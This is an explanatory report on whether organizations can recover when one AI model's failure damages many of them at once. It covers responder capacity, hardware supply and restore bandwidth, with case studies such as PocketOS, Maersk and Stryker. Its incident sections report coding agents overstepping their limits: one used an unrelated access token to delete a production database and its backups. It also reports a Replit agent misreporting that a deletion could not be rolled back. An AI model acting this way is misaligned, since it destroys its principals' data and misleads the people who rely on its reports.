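# Limits on recovery when one AI model's failure hits many organizations at once

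## Recovering from one software failure, and the argument about many at once

In computing, recovery means restoring an organization's systems and data so that it can operate again. Organizations need to recover after disk failures, mistaken deletions, bad updates and attacks, and most do so with some mix of their own staff, backups and outside help. AI agents have added another cause. An AI agent is a program built on an AI model that takes actions by itself, such as editing code or changing a database, and some agents have deleted databases that their owners wanted to keep.

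The best-known accidents of this kind have each struck a single firm. But many firms run agents on the same few models, so a fault in one model could in principle damage thousands of firms on the same day. The people, suppliers, equipment and networks that do repairs can handle only a limited amount of work in a given time, and this limit is their recovery capacity. The question is whether firms that could have recovered on their own might fail to recover when many others need repairs at the same time.

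### One firm, step by step

Suppose an agent at a furniture wholesaler corrupts the order database at three on a Tuesday afternoon. The latest backup, a separate copy from which the firm can rebuild its data, was made at two that morning.

Recovery can't start until someone notices the failure. Staff notice a deleted database within minutes, but wrong prices in a database that otherwise works can go unnoticed for weeks, and every backup made in the meantime copies them. The backup schedules of Railway, a cloud hosting company, give an idea of how long a firm has. According to its help page *Backups*, Railway keeps daily copies for 6 days, weekly copies for 27 days and monthly copies for 89 days. A week after the error, every daily copy made before it has expired, and after three months no clean scheduled copy remains.

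Next the staff stop the cause by taking away the agent's access, since otherwise it may do the same thing to the restored database. Then they find the extent of the damage: which tables were affected, which other systems have read from them since three o'clock, and when the data was last good. The *Guide for Cybersecurity Event Recovery* (2016), from the US standards institute NIST, describes a fictional organization going through this process, once after a data theft and once after ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files and demands money to unlock them. In the ransomware case, the team lists every backup it has and checks that the attack has not encrypted those too, to make sure it has a clean copy to work from. Wunder et al. (2025), who studied how people in three countries protect their own computers, likewise say that a backup makes sense only if someone can restore from it.

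The fifth step is to restore the systems in the right order, because a web shop can't work until its database is running. The process is fairly simple at Railway. The host attaches a new volume (a virtual disk) holding the backup in place of the old volume, keeps the old one detached, and waits for a person to confirm. The restore also removes any backups newer than the chosen one, so anyone who picks too early a date can't then switch to a later backup. Then the wholesaler's staff check that the restored system works and that its contents make sense. Last, they re-enter thirteen hours of orders from emails, payment records and memory.

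In practice these steps overlap, and NIST describes recovery as a gradient, with some systems restored, some partly restored and some still down. Much of the work needs someone who knows the system well. NIST's fictional organization has rehearsed recovery, so it needs little outside help. NIST advises that a firm without that expertise can call on a government agency, an information-sharing body or a commercial security company. Such a firm needs incident responders, who find out what went wrong, stop the damage and direct the repair. It may also need vendor support, meaning help from the company that supplies the failed software, cloud service or backup system.

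A firm decides in advance how fast and how complete its recovery must be. NIST's *Contingency Planning Guide for Federal Information Systems* (2010) defines the usual measures. The recovery time objective is the longest a system may stay down before the effects on everything that depends on it become unacceptable. The recovery point objective is the moment before the failure to which the firm must be able to return its data, so it sets how much recent work the firm accepts losing. With one backup a night, the wholesaler has accepted losing up to 24 hours of orders, and on Tuesday it lost 13 hours of them. It could lose much less by paying for point-in-time recovery, in which the host also stores the database's running log of changes and can rebuild the database as it stood at any chosen moment.

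NIST adds a third measure, the maximum tolerable downtime, which applies to the whole business activity and includes the time spent re-entering lost work. In one NIST example, an office can go 72 hours without processing invoices. If catching up on the lost invoices takes 12 hours, the systems have to be back within 60 hours. Shorter recovery objectives cost more, so NIST tells planners to balance the cost of faster recovery against the cost of downtime. That is sensible advice for one organization, but the right balance depends on what outside help will be available when the failure happens.

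### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS is a start-up whose software car rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On Friday 24 April 2026 it lost its production database, the live one that its customers were working in. Its founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, traced the loss to Cursor, a coding agent then running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. (Cursor itself comes from another US company, Anysphere, as Information Age notes.)

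The agent was doing a routine job in the staging environment, a separate setup for trying out changes, when it found that its credentials did not match. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a volume holding the live data at Railway, PocketOS's hosting provider. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains and did not know that it gave full rights over the account. According to Crane, the deletion took nine seconds and also erased the volume's backups, because Railway stored them in the same volume.

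Crane publicly alerted Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, within ten minutes. More than thirty hours later, Railway still could not say whether it could recover anything. Meanwhile, PocketOS had restored the newest copy it could reach, which was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers arrived at rental firms that had no record of who they were, and Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Crane expected that reconciling the billing records with the restored accounts would take weeks.

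The customer got its data back. In *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, Leib (2026) quotes Crane's announcement on the Sunday that Cooper had the data restored within 30 minutes of finding out, and Cooper confirmed that figure. Mahmoud Abdelwahab wrote for Railway, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, that the customer was running again "with all their data". Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) also describes the restoration as apparently complete.

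Explaining the recovery, Abdelwahab says that Railway keeps "disaster backups" at another site whether or not a customer has set up backups, and that the deletion had made the customer's own backups look unavailable in the dashboard. It is somewhat unclear which copy the engineers used. Either way, PocketOS could reach neither copy and Railway's staff could, so a full recovery required the vendor's help.

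The recovery also took about two days, though the known repair work took only thirty minutes. That count starts when Crane and Cooper got in touch, and Railway's engineers may have done groundwork before then. Even so, most of the delay seems to have been spent waiting for the right person. PocketOS also had an unusual way to shorten the wait, because Crane's post drew more than 6.8 million views. Another Railway customer, docrocket-mad, had lost the database of a children's science education business. In the company forum thread *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, docrocket-mad asked for the same check of the disaster backups, and for an engineer to look at the case before support closed the thread.

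Railway's main change afterwards was to give customers 48 hours to reverse a volume deletion sent by a program, as they already had for deletions made through the dashboard. Previously, a program's deletion took effect at once. The original data still exists during those 48 hours, so the customer can undo the deletion without finding a copy, calling an expert or re-entering anything. Recovery is needed once the original is gone or damaged. Undoing an action takes far less of other people's time, which helps when many firms are in trouble, but it works only for actions that somebody has built an undo for, and only until the period runs out. A delay on deleting volumes would not have helped docrocket-mad, whose mistaken command ran inside the database.

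### The case that software damage is repairable

PocketOS supports the view that destructive agents are a manageable problem. The strongest argument for that view is that data is easy to copy. A burnt factory takes years to replace, but an exact copy of a database costs little to make and can be kept a thousand miles away, so a firm that loses one copy has lost little if a recent one survives. The cause of the loss also makes little difference to the restore. The same offsite copy works after a flood, a failed disk, an angry employee or an agent with the wrong token, so decades of contingency planning largely apply to agents too.

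Past incidents offer some support for this view. In an earlier incident at Replit, a coding platform, the agent told the user, Jason Lemkin, that its deletion could not be rolled back. According to Galileo's *Production Guardrails for AI*, a vendor's page, Lemkin tried the rollback by hand and it worked. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund’s infra* (2024) describes a much larger loss that didn't involve AI, in which Google Cloud deleted the systems of a $124 billion fund. A backup held with another company saved the data. Accidents also prompt repairs to the systems that allowed them, as Railway's did. On this view, a firm hit by an agent's destructive error loses some days to downtime and some recent work. If many firms were hit, the total bill would be very large, but they could pay it, so such errors are costly without being catastrophic.

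There are counterexamples in which an organization did not fully recover from a single failure. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, reported that Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one and destroyed it, and that backups saved only part of the data. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* reports that an agent wiped the finished edit of a television season and the show could not air. A defender of the argument can answer that the familiar remedy is better backups, kept where the agent cannot reach them. That answer seems right for such losses, because a firm with bad backups is in trouble whether or not other firms are.

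The argument is weaker where it multiplies one firm's loss by the number of firms. If *L*(*N*) is the average loss per firm when *N* firms fail together, the total loss is *N* × *L*(*N*). This equals *N* × *L*(1) only if a firm's loss does not depend on how many others fail at the same time. The PocketOS, Replit and Australian fund cases are all evidence about *L*(1), the loss when one firm fails alone.

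### Why "each can" does not give "all can"

Suppose a village has one plumber, who takes two hours to mend a burst pipe, and a leak ruins a house's floors after a day. In an ordinary winter the plumber saves every floor. Then a hard frost bursts forty pipes in one night. The plumber works ten hours and mends five, and most of the other floors are ruined. The day before the frost, any of the forty households would have been right to say it could get a burst pipe mended in time. But each was assuming the plumber would be free, which cannot be true for all forty at once.

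A failure is individually recoverable if the organization could repair it when no other organization had failed. A set of failures is jointly recoverable if existing capacity can repair all of them in time. Every failure in a jointly recoverable set is individually recoverable, but the village example shows that the reverse is not always true.

The reply to the recoverability argument is that an AI model could put firms in the village's position. It has five premises.

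1. Recovery draws on shared, scarce resources. The same incident responders, vendor support staff and spare equipment serve many firms, and so does restore bandwidth, the rate at which stored copies of data can travel back into working systems.
2. One model could fail in thousands of firms within a short failure window, which is the time between the first and the last organization failing from the same cause. This would be a correlated failure: the firms share a cause, and so fail together more often than chance would have it.
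3. The demand for repairs would then exceed recovery capacity, and firms would wait in a recovery queue.
4. Waiting causes harm that prompt repair would have avoided.
5. Capacity could not grow fast enough to prevent this, and neither could the work needed per firm shrink fast enough.

If all five premises hold, some firms suffer lasting damage from failures that would have been recoverable on their own. The argument fails if any one of them is false. For instance, if the same failures were spread over two years, repair firms could handle them as part of their normal work.

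PocketOS supports the first premise fairly directly, since its full recovery depended on a handful of people at one supplier. Those people depend on suppliers too. In May 2026, The Pragmatic Engineer reports, Google Cloud blocked Railway's account and took the whole host offline. Less than a month earlier, Railway's staff had rescued PocketOS. Some of the standard precautions also assume that other organizations are still working. For example, NIST suggests reciprocal agreements, in which organizations promise to help each other after a disaster, but these help very little when both parties are down. NIST also tells planners to ask whether one disaster could strike both the office and the site that stores its backups. Under the first premise, they should also ask whether it could strike a supplier's other thousand customers.

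Those Saturday morning counters also provide some support for the fourth premise, although an awkward weekend is much less serious than lasting damage. We can learn almost nothing about a simultaneous failure in thousands of firms from a single start-up's accident.

The case partly supports the fifth premise and partly weakens it. Some failures have a shared fix, meaning a repair worked out once and applied with little further work in every affected organization. If the village's trouble had been a failed pump at the waterworks, one repair would have served all forty houses. Railway's 48-hour delay was a shared fix, since a single change protected all its customers against the next such deletion. Restoring PocketOS's bookings was different, because they existed only in PocketOS's own backups and no other customer's repair could have supplied them. How much a shared fix can help after a model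 fails therefore depends largely on whether the failure leaves broken software, which one patch may mend everywhere, or missing data, which somebody has to restore firm by firm.

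## Incident responders and vendor support as a shared supply

The argument's first premise, that firms share the resources they need for recovery, is true of only some of the people who do repairs. When the furniture wholesaler's order database fails, its own IT staff know which systems feed the database and what a normal order looks like. Incident responders can investigate a failure at a company they have never seen. The vendor's engineers can reach parts of the system that customers can't, as Railway's engineers did for PocketOS. General IT workers can wipe and reinstall machines once somebody has shown them how.

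In-house IT staff work for their own firm, so a thousand firms that fail on the same day do not compete for them. These staff are hard to replace, since a newcomer needs time to learn how one company's systems fit together, and many small firms have none. But general IT workers are numerous, and people from other jobs can learn the simpler tasks in days. The premise of a shared supply therefore depends mainly on incident responders and vendors' engineers.

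Responders take longer to train, because they learn much of the work on live cases. Dwyer writes in *What drives incident responders* that they learn something from every incident. In November 2026 the insurance broker Marsh said that caseloads were growing faster than response firms could hire and train people, according to EconoTimes' *Incident Responders Report Capacity Strain; Research Tracks AI Intrusions* (2026). Access is probably a bigger obstacle than training to adding engineers at a vendor, because outsiders need the vendor's permission to work inside its systems, and a vendor is unlikely to give strangers that permission during an emergency.

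Responders also depend on vendors. *How Cyber Insurance Shapes Incident Response* (Woods and Böhme, 2021) describes a response firm that published a free tool for investigating Office 365 accounts. The tool used software interfaces that Microsoft had not documented. Microsoft then restricted access to those interfaces, and every response firm that relied on them had to develop a slower method.

### How firms reach responders

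A firm can arrange for incident responders by signing a retainer, a standing contract with a response firm. It can also buy cyber insurance, which usually pays for responders, and choose one from the insurer's approved list, known as a panel. Or it can wait until an incident happens and try to hire responders on the open market.

The panel matters mostly to larger firms. *Strengthening Cyber Resilience Through Insurance* (Pain and Romanosky, 2026) gives estimates that 60–70% of North American and European companies with revenue above $1 billion buy cyber insurance, compared with only 5–10% of those with revenue below $10 million.

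To find out how panels work, Woods and Böhme interviewed 29 people: thirteen IT practitioners, ten insurance professionals, five lawyers and a recruiter. They also collected the panels of 24 insurers. They drew twelve general statements about the market from this evidence, presented them to 61 viewers in an online workshop, and asked for objections. The viewers rejected one statement, that clients often replace their technical firm halfway through an investigation, and the researchers dropped it.

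The 24 panels contained 480 listings, an average of 20 per insurer, but only 151 different firms. The overlap was greatest among the firms that clients need most. Crypsis, a forensics firm that used digital traces to work out what had happened in a computer system, was on 18 panels. Five other forensics firms were each on 13 or more, and the law firm Mullen Coughlin was on 19. Clients of many different insurers therefore share several of the same firms, so a list of twenty names may offer a policyholder less security than it seems to. If each of the 18 insurers that listed Crypsis had sent it two clients on the same morning, it would have received 36 new cases.

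Insurers' claims procedures narrow the choice further. A policy typically tells the client to call a hotline after discovering an incident, and in the United States a law firm usually runs it. The operator recommends a responder from the panel, and most clients accept. If a client hires someone else, the insurer often won't pay the bill. The most famous firms have limited capacity even in normal times and avoid routine cases. As a result, Woods and Böhme conclude, a handful of law firms and 10–20 forensics firms get most of the work. The four law firms with the most listings together handled over 3,500 incidents in 2018, or about ten a day.

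Insurers have good reasons to concentrate work among a few response firms. They typically get 30% off the market rate by promising steady work, and firms that often work together can reuse contracts and start faster. But an insurer that checks whether its panel could serve all its own clients will overestimate the panel's capacity if it ignores other insurers that rely on the same responders.

Insurance experts raised this problem in a March 2023 exercise described in *Red Teaming Analysis of a Widespread Catastrophic Cyber Incident* (Tatar, Nussbaum and colleagues, 2023). They played the insurance industry in a scenario where attackers used a fictional database tool to break into more than 3,000 organizations. The participants warned that relying on so few response firms could itself become a systemic failure and prolong the outages. At their 2018 pace, the four leading law firms would need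 about ten months to handle 3,000 cases. The participants suggested that insurers could let clients choose their own responders. That would help if firms outside the insurers' panels had time to spare, but it would not increase the total number of responders.

The panels probably understate the supply somewhat. Woods and Böhme found that SpearTip, a response firm listed on only one of the 24 panels, reported working over a thousand insurance claims. Their data is also several years old, but Pain and Romanosky describe much the same system in 2026 and add that insurers often choose panel firms more for price than for competence.

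Counting response firms can overstate growth in the number of responders. Gartner's *Market Guide for Digital Forensics and Incident Response Retainer Services* (2024) reports that the number of providers has grown. But Woods and Böhme found that former employees of the dominant firms had founded or were running many of the newer ones. When ten responders leave a large firm to start a small one, the industry gains a provider but no responders.

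### What a retainer guarantees

Firms buy retainers partly because they know responders are scarce. Gartner lists a lack of people as one reason to have a retainer. According to IDC (2025), a market research company, many response firms sell retainers in tiers, and clients in the more expensive tiers get lower hourly rates and better terms on response times. CrowdStrike, a large security company, advertises that its retainer gives "priority access" to its responders.

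How much priority helps a client depends on who else is waiting. If a response firm employs *R* responders, each of whom can work on *c* cases at once, and each case needs *k* responders, the firm can handle *Rc*/*k* cases at a time. In Dwyer's survey, 68% of responders said it was common to be assigned two or more incidents at once, and engagements typically lasted about a month. Assuming a plausible team size of five, a firm with 100 responders working two cases each can handle 40 cases at a time, or roughly 40 new ones a month.

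Suppose this firm has 400 retainer clients, and each has a serious incident once every three years. In an average month, about 11 of them call, and the firm can serve them all at once and still take on other work. Then a faulty AI model damages the systems of a quarter of its clients, and 100 of them call on the same day. Even if every responder were free, only 40 clients would get a team immediately. Another 40 would wait about a month, and the last 20 about two months. Their retainers give them priority over organizations without one, but not over each other.

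The firm could avoid this by employing enough people to serve all 400 clients at once. That would take 1,000 responders, nearly all of them idle in a normal month, and the clients would have to pay for them. Presumably few would, when a rival offers the same service with a tenth of the staff.

Marsh's description of the market in November 2026 is consistent with this. According to EconoTimes, Marsh said that retainer clients may get priority, that a response firm on an insurer's panel has not necessarily reserved any capacity, and that organizations without a retainer may get help on a best-efforts basis. If response times are set by contract, a client whose responder arrives late may have a claim for breach, but the claim would do little to speed up its recovery.

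### How busy responders were in late 2026

In October 2026, a wave of attacks, many of them using AI agents, strained the supply of incident responders. Claims Journal's *Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge* (2026) reports what 16 security, technology and insurance firms told Reuters. Many said breaches were up 30% to 100% compared with the previous year or the rest of 2026. Kroll's cases were up 72% from October 2025, LevelBlue's 60% and Booz Allen Hamilton's 27%.

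Sygnia, an Israeli response firm, faced three times as many attacks as a year earlier. On October 29 alone, it turned away as many victims as it had in the first six months of the year. When one American company tried to pay its ransom, the gang extorting it replied that it was too busy and asked the company to wait.

A caseload two or three times the normal one was enough to exhaust some response firms' capacity. Executives at Mandiant, CrowdStrike and Kroll also said that some organizations seeking emergency help had been turned away, according to EconoTimes, citing NBC News. Those organizations may have found help elsewhere, so the refusals show only that particular firms were full, not that the whole industry was.

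Some firms were not overrun. Rapid7's cases rose 41%, but its count of severe incidents stayed level, and one of its vice presidents was wary of the idea that attackers were overwhelming defenders. Sophos and Huntress had no more incidents than a year before. But case counts can understate the workload. Sophos's billable hours rose 23%, so if those hours went to the same kind of case, the average case took nearly a quarter more work.

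Demand for responders also comes from organizations that turn out not to need help. Wiz, a cloud security company that Google owns, got three times as many requests to investigate *suspected* breaches. *The humans burning out on AI's cyber frontlines* (Sabin, 2026) lists false alarms among the things wearing defenders down. The same would surely happen after a widely used AI model failed. Firms that had escaped damage would still want somebody to confirm it, and they would ask the same responders that the damaged firms needed.

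These figures measure demand, but they don't include the number of responders or the hours each case takes, so we can't use them to estimate how many simultaneous failures the industry could handle. Dwyer's survey comes closest to measuring spare capacity. It found that most responders in 2022 were already used to carrying two or more cases. Supply does not seem to have caught up since. In September, Kelly (2026) reported in *Rising threats and under-resourcing for cybersecurity is taking a toll* that the security workforce was growing too slowly to keep pace with attacks.

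October's figures may also exaggerate the problem for AI accidents. The October cases were mostly break-ins, where responders have to find the intruder, close every access route the intruder created, and often prepare for lawsuits. When an agent deletes a database by mistake, there is no intruder to find, and responders may be able to tell from its logs within minutes what it did, so the work should take fewer hours. But a firm that finds its data corrupted won't necessarily know whether an agent or an attacker did it, and it will need responders to rule out an attacker.

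### Maersk and NotPetya, 2017

The Danish shipping group Maersk is one of the best-documented cases of a large company rebuilding its computers from almost nothing. On 27 June 2017, malicious software now known as NotPetya spread through its network and disabled its Windows machines. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybersecurity Lessons From Maersk's Former CISO* reports a 2025 conference talk by Adam Banks, who was Maersk's chief information security officer (CISO) at the time of the attack. Banks said NotPetya hit 7,000 companies because they did business with Ukraine.

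Banks ordered the whole network shut down, which took six to eight hours. Of the 3,492 computers in the Copenhagen office, eight still worked. Banks phoned IBM's chief executive to ask for staff on standby, and Microsoft's chief executive to ask for help unlocking the machines. Microsoft found a way, but somebody would have had to unlock each device separately, so Maersk decided to rebuild its Windows systems from scratch.

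To recover, Maersk needed its Active Directory, the Windows database that records every user and what each may do. The attack had taken out the directory servers. Backups survived on the company's storage systems, but their index was on an infected server. By luck, a power cut in Lagos had taken the local directory server offline before NotPetya could reach it. The administrator there removed the hard drive, and a company jet collected the administrator and the drive. Banks estimated that the drive saved up to four weeks.

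Accounts differ on how long Maersk took to rebuild. Its chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, said at Davos that the company had reinstalled its entire infrastructure in ten days, a job that would normally take six months (Shepherd, *Maersk rebuilt hefty IT infrastructure a mere 10 days after NotPetya attack*). Deloitte, a consulting firm that helped, says rebuilding the core systems took five weeks. Another Deloitte account, *Delivering sustainable transformation*, gives the same five weeks for the "entire technology estate".

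| Account | Work done | Time | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maersk's chairman, in Shepherd | 4,000 servers, 45,000 PCs and 2,500 applications installed | 10 days | Employees and partners, no number given |
| Deloitte | Core IT rebuilt, including more than 60,000 laptops | 5 weeks | Over 130 professionals in the joint team |
| Maersk's former security chief, in Infosecurity Magazine | Business fully back online | 3 months | About 2,000 in-house staff, 10,000 people from Deloitte and IBM, and borrowed cloud engineers |

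The times could all be correct if each describes a different stage. Maersk could have had most of its machines running after ten days, its core systems restored after five weeks, and the last of its business back after three months. The PC counts may differ for the same reason.

The numbers of people are harder to reconcile. Installing 45,000 PCs in ten days means 4,500 a day. Each person on a team of 130 would have had to install about 35 a day, besides the servers, so many other people must have helped. But if 12,000 people had worked all ten days, they would have spent about two and a half days of labor on each machine, which seems too much for a job that Maersk was teaching to its sales staff. The 10,000 probably includes everyone from the two firms who helped at any point, such as workers in local offices, while Deloitte's 130 were its core team. That is a guess, and Banks was speaking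 eight years after the event.

On any of these accounts, Maersk's recovery was fast because other organizations were still working. Maersk couldn't find enough USB sticks in shops to send the new Windows installation to its offices, so it sent the files over the networks of Microsoft, IBM and Deloitte to those firms' local branches, where staff copied them onto sticks. Maersk also borrowed engineers who worked with Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, from companies that NotPetya had not hit. Banks thinks this was possible because Maersk had been open about the attack.

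Another reason Maersk could borrow engineers was that the companies lending them could spare them. Most of the world's firms were not among the seven thousand victims. If one AI model had failed at both Maersk and the lenders, the lenders would have needed those engineers themselves. Even a company that used the model and had not yet had trouble would probably have kept its engineers, in case the model failed there next.

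The number of helpers raises the same problem. By Banks's figure, Maersk, which had 120,000 employees, used 10,000 outsiders. A hundred companies of that size recovering at once in the same way would need a million. They could manage with fewer by recovering more slowly, but then Maersk's ten days or five weeks would not be a guide to how long each would take.

### Whether ordinary IT workers are enough

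One objection is that most recovery work, such as reinstalling a PC, doesn't require rare specialists. A participant in Tatar and colleagues' exercise recalled that after a flaw was discovered in Log4j, a widely used piece of software, general IT staff did most of the patching and security specialists did relatively little. Other participants suggested moving people from smaller IT roles into response work. If this is right, many more people can do recovery work than there are incident responders.

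Maersk's recovery supports much of this. The company trained sales and support staff to set up PCs from a clean installation so that its technologists could do other work. According to the chairman, the machines were back within ten days, so the training can't have taken long. More importantly, these people were already on Maersk's payroll, and many of them could not do their usual jobs while its systems were down. Every affected company has idle staff like this, so the supply of nonspecialist labor grows with the number of victims, unlike the supply of responders. The first premise is therefore false for this kind of labor.

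But the sales staff could not start until somebody had built a clean installation for them. Before that, Deloitte's specialists had to take NotPetya apart to learn how it spread, or it would have infected the new machines as well. A joint British, Dutch and Indian team ran security checks on over 1,200 new servers in ten days. The missing directory threatened to add weeks, and having more people install PCs would not have shortened that delay.

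Once one team worked out how the malware spread, it could tell every other victim, but each company had to rebuild its own directory. The shortage of people is therefore likely to be worst for tasks that need an expert and have to be repeated at every company.

An AI agent's error may involve more of those tasks than NotPetya did. If an agent corrupts a thousand firms' databases, there may be no PCs for a salesperson with a USB stick to reinstall. Each firm's staff can still slowly reconstruct lost records, as the car rental firms did with PocketOS's bookings, without drawing on anyone else's labor. But finding a hidden copy of a deleted database takes an engineer at the company that hosts it. The wholesaler can't go to another supplier for this, and when a fault hits many of one host's customers, they all need the same few engineers.

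Both Maersk and PocketOS got such help by going to the vendor's chief executive. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told Banks that Maersk's call was not the first such call that day. We can learn little from either case about how quickly a vendor would help the thousandth customer to ask, who would be writing to the ordinary support desk.

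## Spare hardware and the speed of restoring data

Even a firm with all the expert help it needs must have working machines to restore its data onto and a connection fast enough to transfer the data. In a mass failure, it might have to compete with other firms for both.

### When recovery needs new equipment

Most software failures leave the hardware intact. If an agent corrupts the furniture wholesaler's order database, the disks still work, and the staff can restore the data onto them.

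A firm needs new equipment if the failure physically damaged the old, though software failures rarely cause such damage. It may also need some if investigators or an insurer want the original disks as evidence, since restoring data onto a disk overwrites traces of what happened there. Some firms prefer to build a clean system beside the damaged one so that they can compare the two and go back if the restore goes wrong. Railway does this on a small scale when it keeps a customer's old volume after a restore. Keeping both copies takes about twice the space.

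The oil company Saudi Aramco needed many disks at short notice after an attack on 15 August 2012 partly wiped or destroyed 35,000 of its computers within hours. CNNMoney's *The inside story of the biggest hack in history* (2015) relies on the memories of Chris Kubecka, a security consultant Aramco hired afterwards, and Aramco did not respond to CNNMoney's request to confirm them. Oil production continued because it was automated, but employees went back to typewriters and fax machines. The company also stopped selling to tank trucks inside Saudi Arabia, and after 17 days it began giving them oil for free to keep supplies moving.

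To replace its disks, Aramco flew representatives to factories in Southeast Asia. They bought all 50,000 hard drives then on the production line and paid extra to go ahead of other customers. Floods in Thailand had already made drives scarce. According to Kubecka, everyone who bought a drive or a computer between September 2012 and January 2013 had to pay slightly more. Aramco's systems came back online after five months.

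Kubecka probably overstated Aramco's effect on prices. Manufacturers shipped over 500 million hard drives in 2012, so Aramco's 50,000 were less than an hour's output, and the floods explain the higher prices better. Still, Aramco took other customers' places in line and may well have emptied particular factories for a while. A hundred firms with the same needs would have wanted 5 million drives, only about 1% of a year's output. But when manufacturers have already sold everything they can make, each of those drives has to come from another customer's order.

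### Stryker, March 2026

Stryker, an American maker of medical equipment with over 53,000 employees, seems to have lost the use of more machines than Aramco did, but it recovered sooner. On 11 March 2026, attackers used the company's own management software to erase its employees' devices. *Attack on Stryker’s Microsoft environment wiped employee devices without malware* (Paganini, 2026) cites a press report, based on one unnamed source, that nearly 80,000 devices were erased. The attackers claimed more than 200,000. An erased laptop still works, so its owner can set it up again without buying a new one.

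Stryker gave priority to ordering and shipping. On 15 March, it wrote in its *Customer Updates* (2026) that it was still restoring electronic ordering and that sales staff would take orders by hand where they could. On 19 March, it acknowledged that late shipments had forced some hospitals to reschedule operations with personalized implants. On 23 March, critical production lines and plants were coming back. MassDevice (2026) reports that electronic ordering and most manufacturing had returned by late March. On 9 April, 29 days after the attack, Stryker told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that its manufacturing, ordering and distribution were fully working again. According to MedTech Dive (2026), the attack had a material effect on first-quarter results, but Stryker kept its growth forecast for the year.

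We can't attribute the whole difference between one month and five to the hardware, because Aramco was also securing its network and expanding its security team during those five months. Stryker's recovery suggests that when the machines survive, the pace depends mostly on people. Microsoft's response team led Stryker's investigation, with support from specialists at the security company Palo Alto Networks. If a hundred companies had lost their data that morning, they would have competed for those teams much more than for laptops.

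### Hardware supply in late 2026

A firm that does need new equipment will find it scarce and expensive this year. Companies building AI data centers are buying so much memory that other customers are short of it, and the shortage has spread to most products that contain memory chips. In *IT infrastructure shortages are real and lasting. Here's how to cope*, Desmond (2026) quotes the analyst Matt Kimball, who said in August that companies that used to wait 30 to 45 days for equipment were now waiting 6, 12 or even 18 months. Some server prices had more than doubled, and PCs cost 35% to 45% more.

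Later reports show no improvement in supply. *Memory squeeze set to tighten through 2028, Micron says* (Swain, 2026) reports that Micron, one of the main memory makers, said in October that it had already committed most of the next year's supply. In November, TechRadar's *First RAM, now circuit boards* reported that some orders for circuit boards were taking up to 30 months and that HP and Dell were struggling to secure boards for 2027. Hard drives, where large backups are usually stored, are also hard to get. *Seagate to start qualifying record-setting 50TB HDDs in 2027* (Shilov, 2026) reports that Seagate has sold most of its drives through 2028.

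These waits mostly concern equipment that companies buy in bulk, so a small firm that needs ten PCs can probably still find them if it accepts the price. Larger buyers can also pay more, as Aramco did, but for now paying more mainly affects which buyers get servers and adds few servers to the total. Deloitte (2026) expects that new memory factories won't add supply until 2029 or 2030, because building one and scaling up production often takes three to five years. Even a signed contract gives limited protection, because server makers have raised prices by up to 45% months after signing (Ferreira, 2026, *AI server makers hike prices up to 45%*).

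Firms hit by a sudden failure also can't order replacement hardware early. At a Dell event in October, a company executive said that projects can take 60, 90 or 120 days longer if the customer brings Dell in late, according to EconoTimes' *Dell Urges Earlier AI Planning as Component Shortages Strain Timelines* (2026). There is less stock to draw on, too. Tom's Hardware's *Hard drives on backorder for two years*, an earlier report on the shortage, describes makers of memory and flash storage whose buffer had shrunk from two or three months to a few weeks.

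Many firms could manage with the hardware they already have. According to Kimball in CBINEWS's *IT基础设施短缺将持续至2027年底，企业如何渡过难关* (2026), many virtualized servers, which each do the work of several computers, run at only 20% to 30% of capacity. A firm with spare capacity could run a restored system on its existing servers if their disks have room. It could also buy used machines. Forrester's *Rising Infrastructure Costs Aren't A Blip* notes that some vendors now recertify used parts. Or it could rent servers from a cloud provider, which in normal times takes minutes.

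### How fast data can come back

Restore bandwidth depends on several pieces of equipment. The provider's disks have to read the backup, the network has to carry it, and the customer's disks have to write it. These steps can run at the same time, so the slowest one sets the pace. If *D* is the amount of data, the time needed is roughly

*D* / min(reading rate, network rate, writing rate) + checking time.

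Any of the three rates can be the lowest. If a hard drive reads 250 megabytes a second, for example, the provider has to read from five drives at once to fill a 10-gigabit-per-second connection. Writing to a database can be slower than copying files, because the database may also have to rebuild its indexes, the lists it uses to find records quickly. Some of the checking happens at the end. Software can confirm that every byte arrived unchanged, but somebody who knows the business has to confirm that the prices and orders make sense, and a faster network doesn't speed that up.

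Suppose a firm has 100 terabytes (800 trillion bits) of data with a backup provider. Restoring it over a connection of 10 gigabits (10 billion bits) a second takes about 22 hours. Now suppose the provider has 1,000 such customers and can send out 1 terabit a second in total. If all 1,000 restore at once, each gets 1 gigabit a second, and the restore takes about 9 days. A customer that timed a rehearsal at 22 hours therefore can't rely on that figure in a shared failure, because the other 999 customers were not restoring data during the rehearsal.

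This provider's connection is reasonable for nightly backups, which usually copy only what has changed. If 1% of each customer's data changes in a day, the provider receives about 1,000 terabytes a day, or an average of 93 gigabits a second. Its 1-terabit connection is more than ten times as fast as that requires. Few customers would pay to make it another ten times faster so that all of them could restore their data within 22 hours after a shared failure that may never happen.

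The provider could use its connection better by restoring 100 customers at a time at full speed. The first hundred would have their data back within a day, though the last hundred would still wait nine days. Customers could also ask for their most urgent data first. A hospital might need this week's appointments today but be able to wait for scans from the past ten years. If an agent has damaged only one table, the customer needs only that table restored.

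Most small firms have far less data than this. If each had 100 gigabytes, all 1,000 customers could restore at once in about 13 minutes. A connection of 1 terabit a second can carry about 10,800 terabytes a day, enough to restore 108 firms with 100 terabytes each or 108,000 firms with 100 gigabytes each. We therefore can't estimate restore times well from the number of failed firms unless we also know how much data they have lost and how many of them use the same provider. A firm that restores from its own disks doesn't compete for the provider's bandwidth, although an agent with access to the firm's network may be able to delete those copies too.

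### Amazon's outage of October 2025

The nine-day estimate assumes that the provider's systems keep working at full speed under a load they have never carried. In October 2025, part of Amazon's cloud stopped making progress because too many of its machines were trying to recover at once.

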